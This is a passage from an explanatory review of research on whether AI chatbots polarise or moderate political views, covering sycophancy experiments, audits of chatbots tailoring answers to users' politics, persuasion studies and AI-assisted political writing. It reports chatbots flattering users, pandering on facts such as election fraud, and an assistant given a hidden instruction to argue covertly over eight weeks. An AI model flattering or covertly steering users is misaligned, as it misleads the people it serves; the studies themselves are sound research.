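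w[2(s − e) − D]

where *s* is the slant, the number of points by which the chatbot tilts its advice towards each person, and *e* is the slant they expect. In the example, *D* is 60 and *w* is ½. People who expect the right amount of slant always converge, because *s* − *e* is then zero and the gap shrinks by *wD*. The gap grows only if the slant exceeds what they expected by more than half of *D*, which here is 30 points.

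Some of the experimental results fit this account. The gap shrank by 0.26 standard deviations among people who used AI at least weekly and by 0.10 among the rest, as one would expect if experience teaches people how much to discount. It also shrank more in conversations where the chatbot stated more checkable facts, while longer conversations made no difference. But these are correlations, and frequent users may differ from other people in many ways. Mild slant also brings the two people in the example closer together when they take it at face value, so convergence doesn't require discounting.

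People who discount the slant can still learn less than they would from an honest adviser. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) analyses a theoretical AI whose advice is a compromise between accuracy and what the user would like to believe. Sophisticated users subtract the predictable part of the slant, but the advice still varies less with the facts than an honest adviser's would. It is as if the chatbot told the first person something close to 60 whether the evidence pointed to 45 or to 55. Users who underestimate the slant mistake it for information, and their beliefs can polarise.

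Egorov and Sonin also conclude that the distortion matters most when people's political preferences conflict with their beliefs. Someone who supports the congestion charge on principle but suspects that it hurts shops would be more affected than a supporter who already thinks it is harmless. By contrast, the usual worry about echo chambers is that people who are already convinced are most at risk.

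### When the chatbot flatters more

The version told to make people feel confident was much more one-sided, with 77% of the considerations it raised supporting the person's leaning. With this version the convergence almost disappeared, and the gap between the two sides was only 0.03 standard deviations smaller than without a chatbot, which could easily be chance. So sycophancy did push people apart, as the experts had assumed, but even this much of it only cancelled out the effect of the useful information.

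After talking to the flattering version of the chatbot, the two sides were 0.12 standard deviations further apart in how sure they were that the right answer lay in their own direction. The ordinary chatbot had no such effect. Measuring only people's choices would not have revealed this difference in confidence. It matters for groups because people who are surer of their side may be harder to persuade when they meet someone from the other.

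Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 other models from 17 companies, and all of them were less sycophantic than the flattering chatbot in the experiment. 73.5% were also less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot. The models included some that were current in September 2026, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Each received the experiment's 60 standard opening messages, one for each leaning in each task. Every model gave more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, but sycophancy has shown no upward trend since 2024.

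Participants did not want more flattery either. On five-point scales, they rated the flattering version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and they were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again. These differences are tiny, but they fit Naveed and Fain's results and suggest that existing chatbots already agree with people about as much as people want.

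The comparison of models is limited because each model received a single message from a stranger, without the kind of user profile that made models more agreeable in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests. The subject matter also limits the results. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that sycophancy may have stronger effects where identity is at stake, and few people see the number of counting jobs they agree to do as part of their identity. The study also looked at individuals who never went on to talk to one another.

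### The case that chatbots moderate the public

The most prominent optimist about chatbots' effect on politics, where identity is often at stake, is John Burn-Murdoch, who wrote the column *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (*Financial Times*, 28 March 2026). Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) quotes the column's historical argument, which is that the printing press and TikTok amplified radical voices by letting more people reach an audience, while elites and experts dominated radio and television because they were expensive to enter. Burn-Murdoch thinks chatbots resemble radio and television in this respect.

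He took the word "technocratising" from Dan Williams's essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, published earlier that month. Williams argues that chatbots return to experts some of the influence that social media took from them. For example, someone who once got their view of vaccines from an angry video now gets it from a chatbot whose answers mostly follow the scientific consensus.

Burn-Murdoch supported this with a simulation and data from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans' political opinions. The organisational scientist James Rosen-Birch describes the method in a hostile article for UnHerd (2026). Burn-Murdoch used language models as simulated users, gave half of them opinions based on the survey data, and had all of them discuss political subjects with the leading chatbots. He then calculated each user's new opinion as a weighted average of the old opinion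 (80%) and the chatbot's response (20%). He concluded from the resulting shifts that chatbots nudge people away from extreme positions.

If that description is right, much of the conclusion follows from the formula. If the chatbot tells both people in the earlier example 50, the one at 80 moves to 74 and the one at 20 moves to 26, so the gap between them shrinks from 60 to 48. It would also shrink to 48 if the chatbot told both of them 90, or 0, because any answer that is the same for both sides shrinks the gap by a fifth. Under this rule, people can diverge only if the chatbot's answers to them are further apart than their own starting views. We can therefore learn something from the simulation about what chatbots answer, but not about how people respond, because the formula fixes that in advance.

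Rosen-Birch objects to the 20% in particular. Burn-Murdoch based it on a study of political persuasion in *Science*, but the models in that study were instructed to persuade, and it did not find that people generally move a fifth of the way towards a chatbot's position. The criticism is fair, but a different weight would change only the size of the convergence and not its direction. The more serious problem is the assumption that people always move towards the chatbot, since a committed partisan may read a balanced answer and dismiss it.

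People converged after using Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot, even though it was sycophantic. Rosen-Birch's further argument, that sycophancy makes convergence implausible, therefore goes too far.

A study at Chalmers University of Technology tested six models on 107 Swedish political issues. Its results can show where the models stand and whether they cluster near the centre, but not whether using them moves people's opinions there. To find that out, researchers would have to measure people's opinions and compare them with a control group's, as Rathje and colleagues did when they found no clear effect of default GPT-4o.

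William Brady and Eli Finkel reply to the optimists that social media did not have to become polarising either, but its owners earned money by holding people's attention. A chatbot company under the same pressure has a reason to give users answers they like, and a chatbot that knows its user's politics can tailor its answers to them. The evidence on demand for flattery suggests that this incentive may be weaker than it looks, at least for flattery beyond the present level. Researchers can test directly whether chatbots already personalise their politics.

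### Do both sides get the same answer?

*AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026) audited ChatGPT-4o and Grok by having another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, play users with five political outlooks, from the populist right to the anti-establishment left. These simulated users argued with the chatbots about immigration, elections and vaccines without naming their ideology. The audit found that the chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations and recommended different news sources to users with different politics.

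ChatGPT even tailored its restaurant and book recommendations. It suggested health-food and vegan restaurants to the far-left users much more often than to anyone else, and two-thirds of its recommendations of George Orwell went to the far-right users.

The 60–90% figure comes from simulated users who were told to win the chatbot over and who decided for themselves when they had succeeded. The positions they argued for were not always opposites. For example, the far-right user argued that questioning elections is a legitimate democratic act, and the mainstream liberal argued that US elections are overwhelmingly secure. A chatbot can agree with both without contradicting itself. Bisbee and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper limit, because real people express their politics less clearly and consistently than the simulated users did.

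Their better evidence comes from factual questions that they asked in identical words at the end of every conversation, such as whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT flatly said no to more than 85% of the centrist and liberal users but to only about 60–70% of the far-right ones. Users who didn't get a flat no typically got a softer answer that acknowledged "concerns" before saying that investigations had found no evidence. ChatGPT's answers hardly depended on the user's politics when the question was about the main cause of global warming or whether vaccines do more harm than good. So both sides mostly got the same facts, but on elections ChatGPT stated them less firmly to the users most likely to doubt them.

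To see whether something similar happens with real people, the team looked at 7,674 political conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with older versions of ChatGPT. They scored each user's and ChatGPT's vocabulary from −1 (liberal terms such as "undocumented worker") to +1 (conservative terms such as "illegal immigrant"). When a user's score was one point higher, ChatGPT's was about 0.32 points higher, even among conversations on the same topic. This may not all be pandering, since people also tend to reuse each other's words in ordinary conversation. But it suggests that the audit's results are not purely a product of two models talking to each other.

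GPT-4o is an old model by now. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, tested six newer systems in 7,500 conversations. His scripted users were identical except for their politics, which they revealed in small talk before asking a question and pressing twice for a direct answer. On abortion, the systems behaved very differently:

- GPT-5.5 answered and took the user's side, whichever side that was.
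- Gemma 4, from Google, refused to take a position with anyone.
- Claude Opus 4.8 gave a position to 35% of strongly conservative users and to almost nobody else, but did not adapt it to them.
- Grok 4.3 sided with conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers.

In the earlier example, a chatbot that mirrors both people exactly leaves them at 80 and 20, no further apart than before. But it may make them surer, and it takes the place of a source that might have brought them closer. To see the effect of Grok's pattern, suppose that the person at 80 is liberal and the person at 20 is conservative, and that the chatbot tells the liberal 50 and the conservative 20. If each again moves halfway towards the chatbot's answer, they end up at 65 and 20. The gap shrinks from 60 to 45, which counts as convergence, but only the liberal has moved, and their average falls from 50 to 42.5.

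A model's average answer can hide all of this. Timoneda points out that on a scale from 0 to 10, a system that refuses every question (researchers commonly score a refusal as the midpoint), one that gives everybody a balanced answer and one that agrees with whoever is asking could all average 5. Judged by their averages alone, all three would look centrist. Grok 3 accommodated liberals on abortion and Grok 4.3 did not, a change that Grok's average answer did not reveal.

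How much chatbots adapt to users also depends on the topic. All six systems agreed with users about pineapple on pizza, so all of them can adapt. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six kept the same position whoever was asking, and Grok conceded the most to climate sceptics. Chatbots therefore seem least likely to divide people over well-established facts and most likely to divide them over contested values, where the answer depends on which chatbot they use.

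A chatbot may also apply what it has learned about someone's politics to other subjects. For *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers fed typical Republican or Democratic opinions into ChatGPT through its memory and custom instructions. They then asked eight questions on unrelated topics, and the answers varied with the politics ChatGPT had inferred. Grok did something similar in Timoneda's audit when users revealed their views on abortion and then asked about gun control.

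People can also sort themselves by choosing a chatbot that shares their politics. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information...* (2026), participants chose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot, and 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning one while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. The sorting was far from complete, since over a third of conservatives chose the left-leaning chatbot. If chatbots with open political loyalties became common, Burn-Murdoch's comparison with television might still hold, but the better parallel would be partisan cable news.

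### A moderate answer and a correct one

Burn-Murdoch predicts that chatbots will move people towards views that are "more moderate and expert-aligned", but the moderate view and the expert view can be very different. In Timoneda's audit, the top of the climate scale stands for the scientific consensus that warming is serious and caused by humans, so a chatbot that answered 5 out of 10 would be moderate but wrong about the science.

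Convergence doesn't always make people more accurate. When the two people at 80 and 20 both infer 50 from the advice, they end up at 65 and 35. If the right answer is 50, their average error falls from 30 points to 15. If the right answer is 80, their average error stays at 30, because the first person's error rises from 0 to 15 while the second person's falls from 60 to 45. Their combined estimate is 50 both before and after the advice, so it is no more accurate even though they disagree less.

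Questions such as abortion have no expert answer to converge on, and people can reasonably reject the middle position as they can any other. It is also unclear whose idea of the middle a chatbot represents. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* found that ChatGPT's answers to a user it knew nothing about most resembled those it gave to left-leaning users. Suppose it answers 60 to both people, with 80 again as the liberal position. They end up at 70 and 40, which halves the gap but moves their average 5 points toward the liberal side. Conservatives might reasonably object to calling that moderation, just as liberals might object to Grok's version of it.

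Whether people end up better informed also depends on what the chatbot replaces. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes an experiment in which people researched subjects such as immigration and climate change with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral. They gained as much political knowledge as people who used Google Search, but no more, and other research suggests that what people learn from AI summaries may be shallower. So people who would otherwise have searched the web may gain little from using a chatbot. Burn-Murdoch's argument is more plausible for people who would otherwise have opened TikTok, and testing it would require comparing chatbots with TikTok.

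## Can a chatbot built to challenge people reduce polarisation?

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment used an ordinary chatbot that wasn't designed to bring people together. Other researchers have tried to do this by instructing a model to argue with its user, steer the user towards the middle or speak for the opposing party. Default models rarely behave like this, so we can learn little about everyday use from the results. Rathje and colleagues' experiment with a disagreeable chatbot gave an early sign that such instructions have some effect.

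### Arguing people towards the middle

*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) describes the most direct attempt to reduce polarisation with a chatbot. In December 2024, Walter asked Americans how much the next administration should support Ukraine, from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win). He excluded everyone who chose 4 (keep support at its current level). The remaining 811 people could chat with GPT-4o for six minutes.

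For one group, the chatbot was instructed to persuade people to choose option 4, the middle position, and to say openly that it thought this option was best. It had two lists of fact-checked arguments, one for people who wanted less support and one for people who wanted more. If someone at 7 would not move to 4, it was to try for 6.

In this group, 32.8% moved closer to the middle, compared with 9.1% in the control group, though most people in both groups didn't move. The average distance from the midpoint fell by 0.39 points more than in the control group. Walter describes this as a fall in polarisation of about 20 percentage points. The largest possible distance is 3 points, and 0.39 is 13% of that, so the 20 is presumably a share of people's starting distance. About a month later, Walter surveyed the same people again under a different researcher's name so that they would not connect the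 two surveys. About 70% took part, and the effect was still there.

Walter calls the control group's chatbot neutral, but its instructions were to make people feel validated and leave them more confident in their opinion. This could have inflated the result by making the control group more extreme. But the gap between liberals and conservatives rose only from 1.80 to 1.84 in the control group, while it fell from 1.86 to 1.58 in the group that used the persuasive chatbot, so nearly all of the difference came from that chatbot.

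That is a 15% fall in ideological polarisation, the gap between the liberal and conservative averages. The gap narrowed by 0.32 points relative to the control group. It would have narrowed by 0.78 if every liberal had started above 4, every conservative had started below it, and everyone had moved 0.39 points inwards. It narrowed less because people's politics predicted their views on Ukraine rather loosely. For example, when a liberal who had wanted less aid moved up to 4, the liberal average rose further above the conservative one.

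Affective polarisation barely changed. People felt no warmer towards those with a very different opinion and were no more likely to think those people shared their moral values, but they said they understood them better.

### Was it the chatbot or the arguments?

In August 2025 Walter ran a second experiment, with 838 people, on whether the US should admit fewer immigrants each year. Some chatted with GPT-4o. Others chatted with a participant from the opposite side, who had instructions to draw them towards the middle and would earn $1 for changing their opinion. A third group read a page of text. All three formats used the same list of arguments.

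Walter reports that each format reduced polarisation by about 10 percentage points, with no significant difference between them. The evidence is weaker than in the first experiment because the fall among people who talked to a human could be due to chance, and there was no untreated control group. Walter had also again excluded everyone at the midpoint, so careless answers to the second survey would have been enough to move some people closer to it.

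Still, a page of text did at least as well as a conversation. People enjoyed the AI chat most and felt that it addressed their concerns best, but neither feeling predicted who changed their mind once Walter controlled for learning and trust. The people who changed their minds were those who said they had learned something new or come to see familiar facts differently, especially if they trusted the source. The AI chats contained more arguments than the human ones (a median of five against three), but within the AI chats, each additional argument was associated with slightly less opinion change. These are only correlations, but Argyle and colleagues (2025) found something similar in an experiment, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. Tailoring a message to the reader, or letting the reader discuss it with an AI, made it hardly more persuasive than a single generic message.

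New arguments therefore seem to account for most of the change in people's positions, which agrees with Sunstein's explanation of why deliberative polls don't polarise. *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence. In the study, 527 Americans argued for or against their own view, most of them with an AI and 58 in an essay. People who defended their own view, and so heard the opposing case from the AI, moved 0.20 standard deviations further towards the other side than people who made the opposing case themselves. For people arguing against their own view, using the AI was no better than writing an essay.

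### A polite opponent and a blunt one

People's positions and feelings can respond to different things. *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,035 people in total. Participants rated their views on four subjects, including gun regulation and aid to Ukraine, then discussed with GPT-4o-mini the subject on which their views were most extreme.

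The chatbot argued against people in every version except the control, where they had a pleasant chat about firefighters. The blunt version didn't hedge its claims or acknowledge the other person's points. The receptive version did both, and the listening version also asked questions.

Compared with the control group, the blunt chatbot made positions less extreme by 0.28 standard deviations and the listening one by 0.27, or roughly 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 5. So politeness made no difference to positions. (These figures pool both experiments; in the first alone, the differences between groups could have been chance.)

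People who had talked to the listening chatbot felt warmer towards humans who disagreed with them, by 0.23 standard deviations compared with the firefighter group and by 0.55 compared with the blunt group. The blunt chatbot must therefore have left people colder than a chat about firefighters did. Both chatbots were equally successful at moving opinions towards the middle, so measuring opinions alone would have missed this difference.

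Compared with the blunt chatbot, the listening one also made people 0.29 standard deviations more willing to talk to a person who disagreed with them. Hruschka and Appel measured everything immediately after the chat, so how long these effects last is unknown. In one small test, people answered the polite chatbot politely, but they were no more receptive than anyone else when they then replied to another participant's opinion on a different subject.

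### An opponent who doesn't fit the stereotype

A chatbot can also change what people believe about the other side without persuading them to give up their own views. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) asked 1,983 Democrats and Republicans to choose an issue and write down their position on it. Each person then discussed it briefly with a GPT-4.1 chatbot that spoke as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. In the comparison group, the chatbot spoke as a member of the person's own party and agreed with them, as in most political conversations.

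Kim and colleagues measured affective polarisation as people's warmth towards their own party minus their warmth towards the other, on scales from 0 to 100. They also measured perceived polarisation, or how far apart people think the two parties stand on the issue. Before the chat, affective polarisation averaged 47.5 points and perceived polarisation averaged 49.5.

Both gaps shrank most when a chatbot from the other party agreed with the participant. Relative to the comparison group, the gap in warmth fell by 5.3 points and the perceived gap by 9.6. A chatbot from the participant's own party that disagreed reduced them by 3.1 and 4.6. Neither chatbot measurably changed people's own positions.

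The version with an opponent that agreed with people made them warmer towards the other party, while the version with an ally that disagreed mostly made them cooler towards their own. Whether the second effect is an improvement is debatable. The comparison may also overstate the benefit of both versions, because some of the difference may come from the agreeing ally in the comparison group having made people more partisan.

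The experiment also did not establish that people's new beliefs were more accurate. The researchers assigned agreement at random, so a Democrat might meet a "Republican" whose view few Republicans share. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) did test accuracy. The researchers instructed a chatbot to answer as a typical member of the other party and compared people's guesses about that party with its members' real answers. Democrats began by greatly underestimating how much Republicans care about buying environmentally friendly products. After ten minutes with the chatbot, both parties' guesses were more accurate, by an average of 0.39 points on a five-point scale. The chatbot also understated Republicans' concern, scoring 3.08 where real Republicans averaged 3.73, but the Democrats' initial guesses had been further off.

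In a separate experiment, Democrats who had spoken to the Republican chatbot rated Republicans at 29.2 out of 100 for warmth, compared with 17.0 among those who had debated cats and dogs with a chatbot and 17.1 among those who had played Space Invaders. The researchers had a model score the conversations, and the political chatbots stood out more for content that contradicted the stereotype than for friendliness. This seems to conflict with Hruschka and Appel's finding that manner matters. Perhaps people don't expect courtesy from someone who disagrees with them, so the courtesy also counts as evidence against the stereotype.

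These gains fade quickly. In the last of Lira Luttges and colleagues' studies, the chatbot raised warmth by 9.75 points immediately, but a week later the gain was about 1 point, which could be chance. Pooling two follow-ups did show a small lasting effect, mainly among the most extreme partisans. Kim and colleagues surveyed people again after at least four weeks and found almost no remaining effect, except that people whose own party's chatbot had contradicted them still saw themselves as further from their party. Walter's effect on positions, by contrast, was still present after a month. People may retain an argument more easily than a warm feeling, which a week of political news could weaken.

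### Eight weeks of covert argument

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers asked people to talk about politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant with web search and voice input, and 3,160 people used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other groups had an unmodified assistant. At the end, one of those groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

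Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 percentage point with the covert argument and 21 points with the open conversation. The 1-point effect could easily be zero, although the more sensitive attitude scale detected a small effect.

This is largely because the subject seldom came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economics news and suggested topics to create more openings. When the assistant did mention it, the relevant sentences totalled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. But rarity doesn't fully explain the result, because users whose habits gave the assistant more openings received more than twice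 as many of these arguments as those with the fewest, and were no more persuaded.

The comparison favours the open conversation in one respect, because the researchers measured its effect within minutes, while some of the covert arguments were weeks old. Among people who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099, nearly three times the overall covert figure but less than a third of the effect of the open conversation.

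Users also rated the covertly arguing assistant as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that wanted a bigger effect would have to make the assistant raise the subject more often or argue harder, and either would make the covert arguing easier for users to detect.

So a hidden instruction on a single subject looks like a poor way to change a population's views, including for anyone who hopes to depolarise the public without its noticing.

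The result may not hold for slow influence in general, because a chatbot that slanted every political answer would have many more chances to influence people than one that slanted only its answers on basic income. Velez and colleagues also used a restrained instruction and did not train the model to persuade. They note that even an effect this small could matter in a close election.

### Who chooses the direction?

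Any method that can moderate people's views might also make them more extreme. The evidence on this is mixed. Walter's control chatbot was told to strengthen people's opinions, and only 6.7% of its users became more extreme. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that an AI instructed to weaken people's views lowered their confidence for up to 21 days, while one instructed to strengthen them had no detectable effect. People presumably know most of the arguments for their own side already, and those near the end of a scale can't move much further.

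But Rathje and colleagues' validating chatbot made attitudes more extreme. In a preliminary 2026 study, cited by He and colleagues in their work on left- and right-leaning fact-checking chatbots, language models raised belief in conspiracy theories as effectively as they lowered it. Chatbots may therefore persuade people towards extreme views as well as moderate ones.

A designer can also do harm without making anyone more extreme. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* describes US trials in which six minutes with a chatbot that backed a candidate moved support by nearly 4 points out of 100. If such a chatbot reached only one party's voters, it could narrow the gap between the parties' supporters by winning those voters over to the other side.

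The designer of such a chatbot has to choose which position counts as the middle. Walter used the current level of aid, which he called "a debatable design choice" in an earlier draft and defended partly by saying it was the most popular answer. His chatbot's instructions included the argument "We don't pay all that much", with a figure of 0.35% of GDP, for people who wanted less aid, and "We pay a lot", with a figure of $175 billion, for people who wanted more. Both figures had passed a fact-check. The same selective use of true facts misled the simulated users in Chandra and colleagues' model, but here the aim was to steer people towards moderate views. Hruschka and Appel add that some disagreements should not end in the middle, for instance when one side's position is racist.

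### Would anyone use one?

People tend to prefer chatbots that agree with them, and mostly did in these experiments. Walter's participants enjoyed and trusted the persuasive chatbot less than the validating one. Kim and colleagues' participants were most satisfied with the ally who agreed. Their satisfaction was 0.80 points lower on a five-point scale when an ally disagreed and 0.28 points lower when an opponent agreed. Hruschka and Appel's results suggest that good manners can partly make up for disagreeing, since people were far more willing to talk again to the listening chatbot than to the blunt one.

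It may be fairer to compare such a chatbot with a human opponent, whom many people avoid altogether. Lira Luttges and colleagues asked partisans to choose between talking about immigration for three minutes with someone from the other party and spending time contemplating their own death. On average, participants found the conversation as unwelcome as 9.65 minutes of contemplation if the partner was human, and 5.06 minutes if it was an AI. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, describes experiments in which people were also more open to an opposing message when they believed an AI had written it.

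Once people are in the conversation, a chatbot can still be useful when its politics differ from theirs. He et al. found that fact-checks shifted trust in headlines even when the chatbot and the user had opposing politics, though wrong fact-checks shifted it too. Talking to an AI can also lead people to talk to a human. After five minutes with a chatbot from the other party, 67% of participants in Lira Luttges et al. chose to talk to a real member of that party, compared with 61% of those who had debated cats and dogs. The alternative was again three minutes of thinking about death, so the figures are weak evidence of how many people would seek out such a conversation in ordinary life.

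## What happens to political discussion when people write with AI?

Suppose the woman who thinks the congestion charge hurts shops makes her case to her neighbours on a local forum, and a chatbot helps her write her posts. Her neighbours read a mixture of her sentences and the model's, and they usually can't tell which is which. They judge from these posts how strongly she feels, whether she is worth answering and what people on her side are like.

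### Reddit before and after ChatGPT

In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) looked for the effects of writing with AI on r/politics, the largest political forum on the discussion site Reddit. They collected 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people and compared the three months before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 with the three months after. They then subtracted the change over the same months a year earlier to cancel out ordinary seasonal swings.

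They scored each comment's political slant by comparing its vocabulary with that of 2021 speeches in the US Congress. Phrases that Democrats used more often, such as "gun violence", moved the score towards −1, and those that Republicans used more often, such as "gas prices", moved it towards +1. They then classified each person as liberal-leaning or conservative-leaning by their average score between June and the start of December 2021.

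This measure of slant is crude. A liberal who attacks "voter ID laws" uses a phrase that counts as conservative, and at least half of all comments scored exactly zero. Wang and colleagues checked the scores against seven machine-learning measures of slant. All seven correlated positively with the scores, but even the best accounted for only about 0.1% of the variation in them.

After ChatGPT's release, comments by liberal-leaning authors were 0.0030 points more liberal than the previous year's pattern would predict, and comments by conservative-leaning authors were 0.0026 points more conservative. The scale is 2 points long, but most comments score so close to zero that, by the researchers' calculation, a shift of about 0.003 would move a median comment into the most extreme 30% of its side.

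The comments also became slightly more civil. Toxicity, a program's estimate of the share of readers who would call a comment toxic, fell by about 0.002 from an average of 0.173, or about 1%. That drop would take a median comment to roughly the mildest 20%, but only because scores are bunched here too, with a median of just 0.003. The comment-by-comment estimate is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, though averages by author and day show a clearer fall. A second measure, hostility, fell by about 0.004 from an average of 0.504, which is small but very unlikely to be chance.

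### How replies could become more partisan and more polite

Wang and colleagues attribute both changes to how people use chatbots to reply. Someone pastes in a post and asks for a response, and the model, which tends to agree with whatever it is given, writes something that leans towards the post. Replies that the researchers classed as AI-assisted did lean further towards the side they were answering than the same people's earlier comments had, and they shifted more than replies classed as human.

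A liberal's reply to another liberal therefore becomes more liberal, and her reply to a conservative becomes more moderate. The first effect was larger. Suppose her comments normally score −1 on the scale from −3 to +3, and with AI her replies to liberals score −1.6 and her replies to conservatives −0.8. If half her replies go to each side, her average moves to −1.2. If 80% go to liberals, which is more realistic on a site where people mostly talk to their own side, it moves to −1.44.

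AI models tend to write courteously to everyone. Researchers have usually found that extremity and incivility rise together, and Wang and colleagues think this is because people become more partisan by quarrelling. But people can also become more partisan when they and an AI agree, so ideological polarisation can rise while hostility falls.

Some details fit this account badly. Hostility fell about as much in replies to allies as in replies to opponents (by 0.0058 and 0.0055 among conservatives), so the gap between the two barely changed. That looks more like a general improvement in manners than a fall in affective polarisation.

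Tone also improved most among the most active 10% of authors, who showed little sign of using AI. The other 90% began to write more like machines, and their slant shifted about four times as far, but their hostility fell much less. Wang and colleagues suggest that polite AI comments changed the forum's norms, so that people who wrote for themselves became politer too. That is possible, though three months is a short time for norms to change.

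### Was it ChatGPT?

Nobody has a record of which comments people wrote with AI, so the researchers inferred this from the text. They looked for longer comments, more passive verbs, wording that an older language model could easily predict, and a low "human" score from an OpenAI detector. When they analysed replies, they classed the 30% of comments with the lowest human scores as AI-assisted. This cut-off would label some comments as AI-assisted even if nobody used AI.

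The detector seems to have worked poorly on Reddit. It gave the average comment only a 28.6% chance of being human, although three of the four three-month periods in the data came before ChatGPT existed. One comment whose author openly quoted ChatGPT scored 13%, only slightly below the median of 16.5%. Comments with low human scores also tend to be long. A long reply has more room to repeat the partisan phrases in the post it answers, so length alone could produce some of the apparent echo.

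Early adoption was probably too limited to produce such a shift. Among the less active liberals, the average human score fell by about 0.010 after the release. If AI-written comments typically score 0.13, like the one confirmed case, and other comments score 0.286, that fall would mean AI wrote about 6.5% of the group's comments. To move the group's average slant by the reported 0.0082, each of those comments would have had to be about 0.126 points more liberal, which is 3.6 times the standard deviation of all the slant scores. The detector is too unreliable for these figures to be exact, but the required difference in slant is large.

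The US midterm elections on 8 November 2022, three weeks before the release, were another possible cause. When Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with election day as the starting point, the two sides did not move apart. They also found no polarisation when they used false release dates six months and a year before the real one. They conclude that neither the election nor an existing trend explains their result.

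However, a false date should have roughly no effect, and both of these had effects about as large as the real date's, but in the opposite direction. The published estimates suggest why. The table shows how the same authors' average slant changed from its autumn 2021 level, calculated from those estimates. Positive numbers mean the slant became more conservative.

| Period | Liberal-leaning authors | Conservative-leaning authors |
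|---|---|---|
| September–November 2021 | 0 | 0 |
| December 2021–February 2022 | +0.0029 | −0.0029 |
| September–November 2022 | +0.0043 | −0.0020 |
| December 2022–February 2023, after ChatGPT | +0.0042 | −0.0023 |

In the winter when ChatGPT was released, liberal-leaning authors hardly moved and conservative-leaning authors became very slightly less conservative. Nearly all of the estimated effect comes from the winter before, when both groups moved towards the centre. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the groups deviated from their earlier pattern but did not move further apart in absolute terms.

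The earlier move towards the centre is probably *regression to the mean*, the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by more average ones. The researchers sorted people by what they wrote up to 1 December 2021. Someone who happened to mention gun violence twice that autumn counted as liberal-leaning, and when they wrote about something else in December, their score fell towards zero even though their politics hadn't changed.

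This artefact should be largest among people who rarely comment and people with extreme starting scores, and the estimated effect was largest in those groups. It would also explain the result for the false date six months early. Liberal-leaning authors appeared to become 0.0033 points more liberal in the summer of 2021, just as the sorting period began.

So the Reddit data give little reason to believe that ChatGPT drove the two sides apart. The finding on hostility is more robust, because the researchers did not sort people by tone and hostility did fall that winter. But the end of an election campaign could also calm a political forum, and the false-date tests covered only slant. Wang and colleagues stress that they measured posts and can't tell whether anyone's beliefs changed.

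### The same opinions with and without AI

Studies that have the same people write with and without AI provide better evidence. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write a paragraph about each of three political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another paragraph from the writer's rating, notes or draft, which the writer could edit until it reflected their opinion. A separate group of 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved.

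When they used AI, the same writers seemed more extreme by 4.5 points out of 100 and more confident by 7.8, but also friendlier by 4.5 and less angry by 3.7. Wang and colleagues describe the same combination of partisan content and mild tone, but the comparison here is much cleaner. These writers were not replying to anyone, so AI can make political writing look more extreme even when there is no post to echo.

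Writers could edit the AI paragraphs, but they edited only 23% of them, mostly lightly, and preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases. About half of those who preferred it said it reflected their opinion better. Yet most writers said they did not want AI to make them look more extreme. In a follow-up experiment, warning writers that AI tends to do this had no reliable effect on how often they edited or preferred its text.

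Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position did not clearly help either. The added extremity fell from 7.4 points to 3.4 when the model generated several versions and a trained program picked the one whose position looked closest to the writer's own. But writers then preferred the AI version in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. Readers tend to see the same paragraphs as extreme, confident and clear, so making the text less extreme also made it seem less confident and clear. A company that fixed the problem might therefore end up with a less popular product.

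The distortion also affected readers. In another experiment, with 7,996 people, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions further than human-written ones did, by 1.41 points on a 100-point scale. The difference was 2.87 points where AI had most changed the impression the writer made, and was not significant where AI had changed it little.

If both camps write this way, each will see the other as more extreme than it is, but also as friendlier. People may also misjudge their own side, and social comparison could then push them towards more extreme positions. Röttger and colleagues did not test this, and their main result is about how people appear to others, not what they privately think.

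### Writers who come round to the assistant's view

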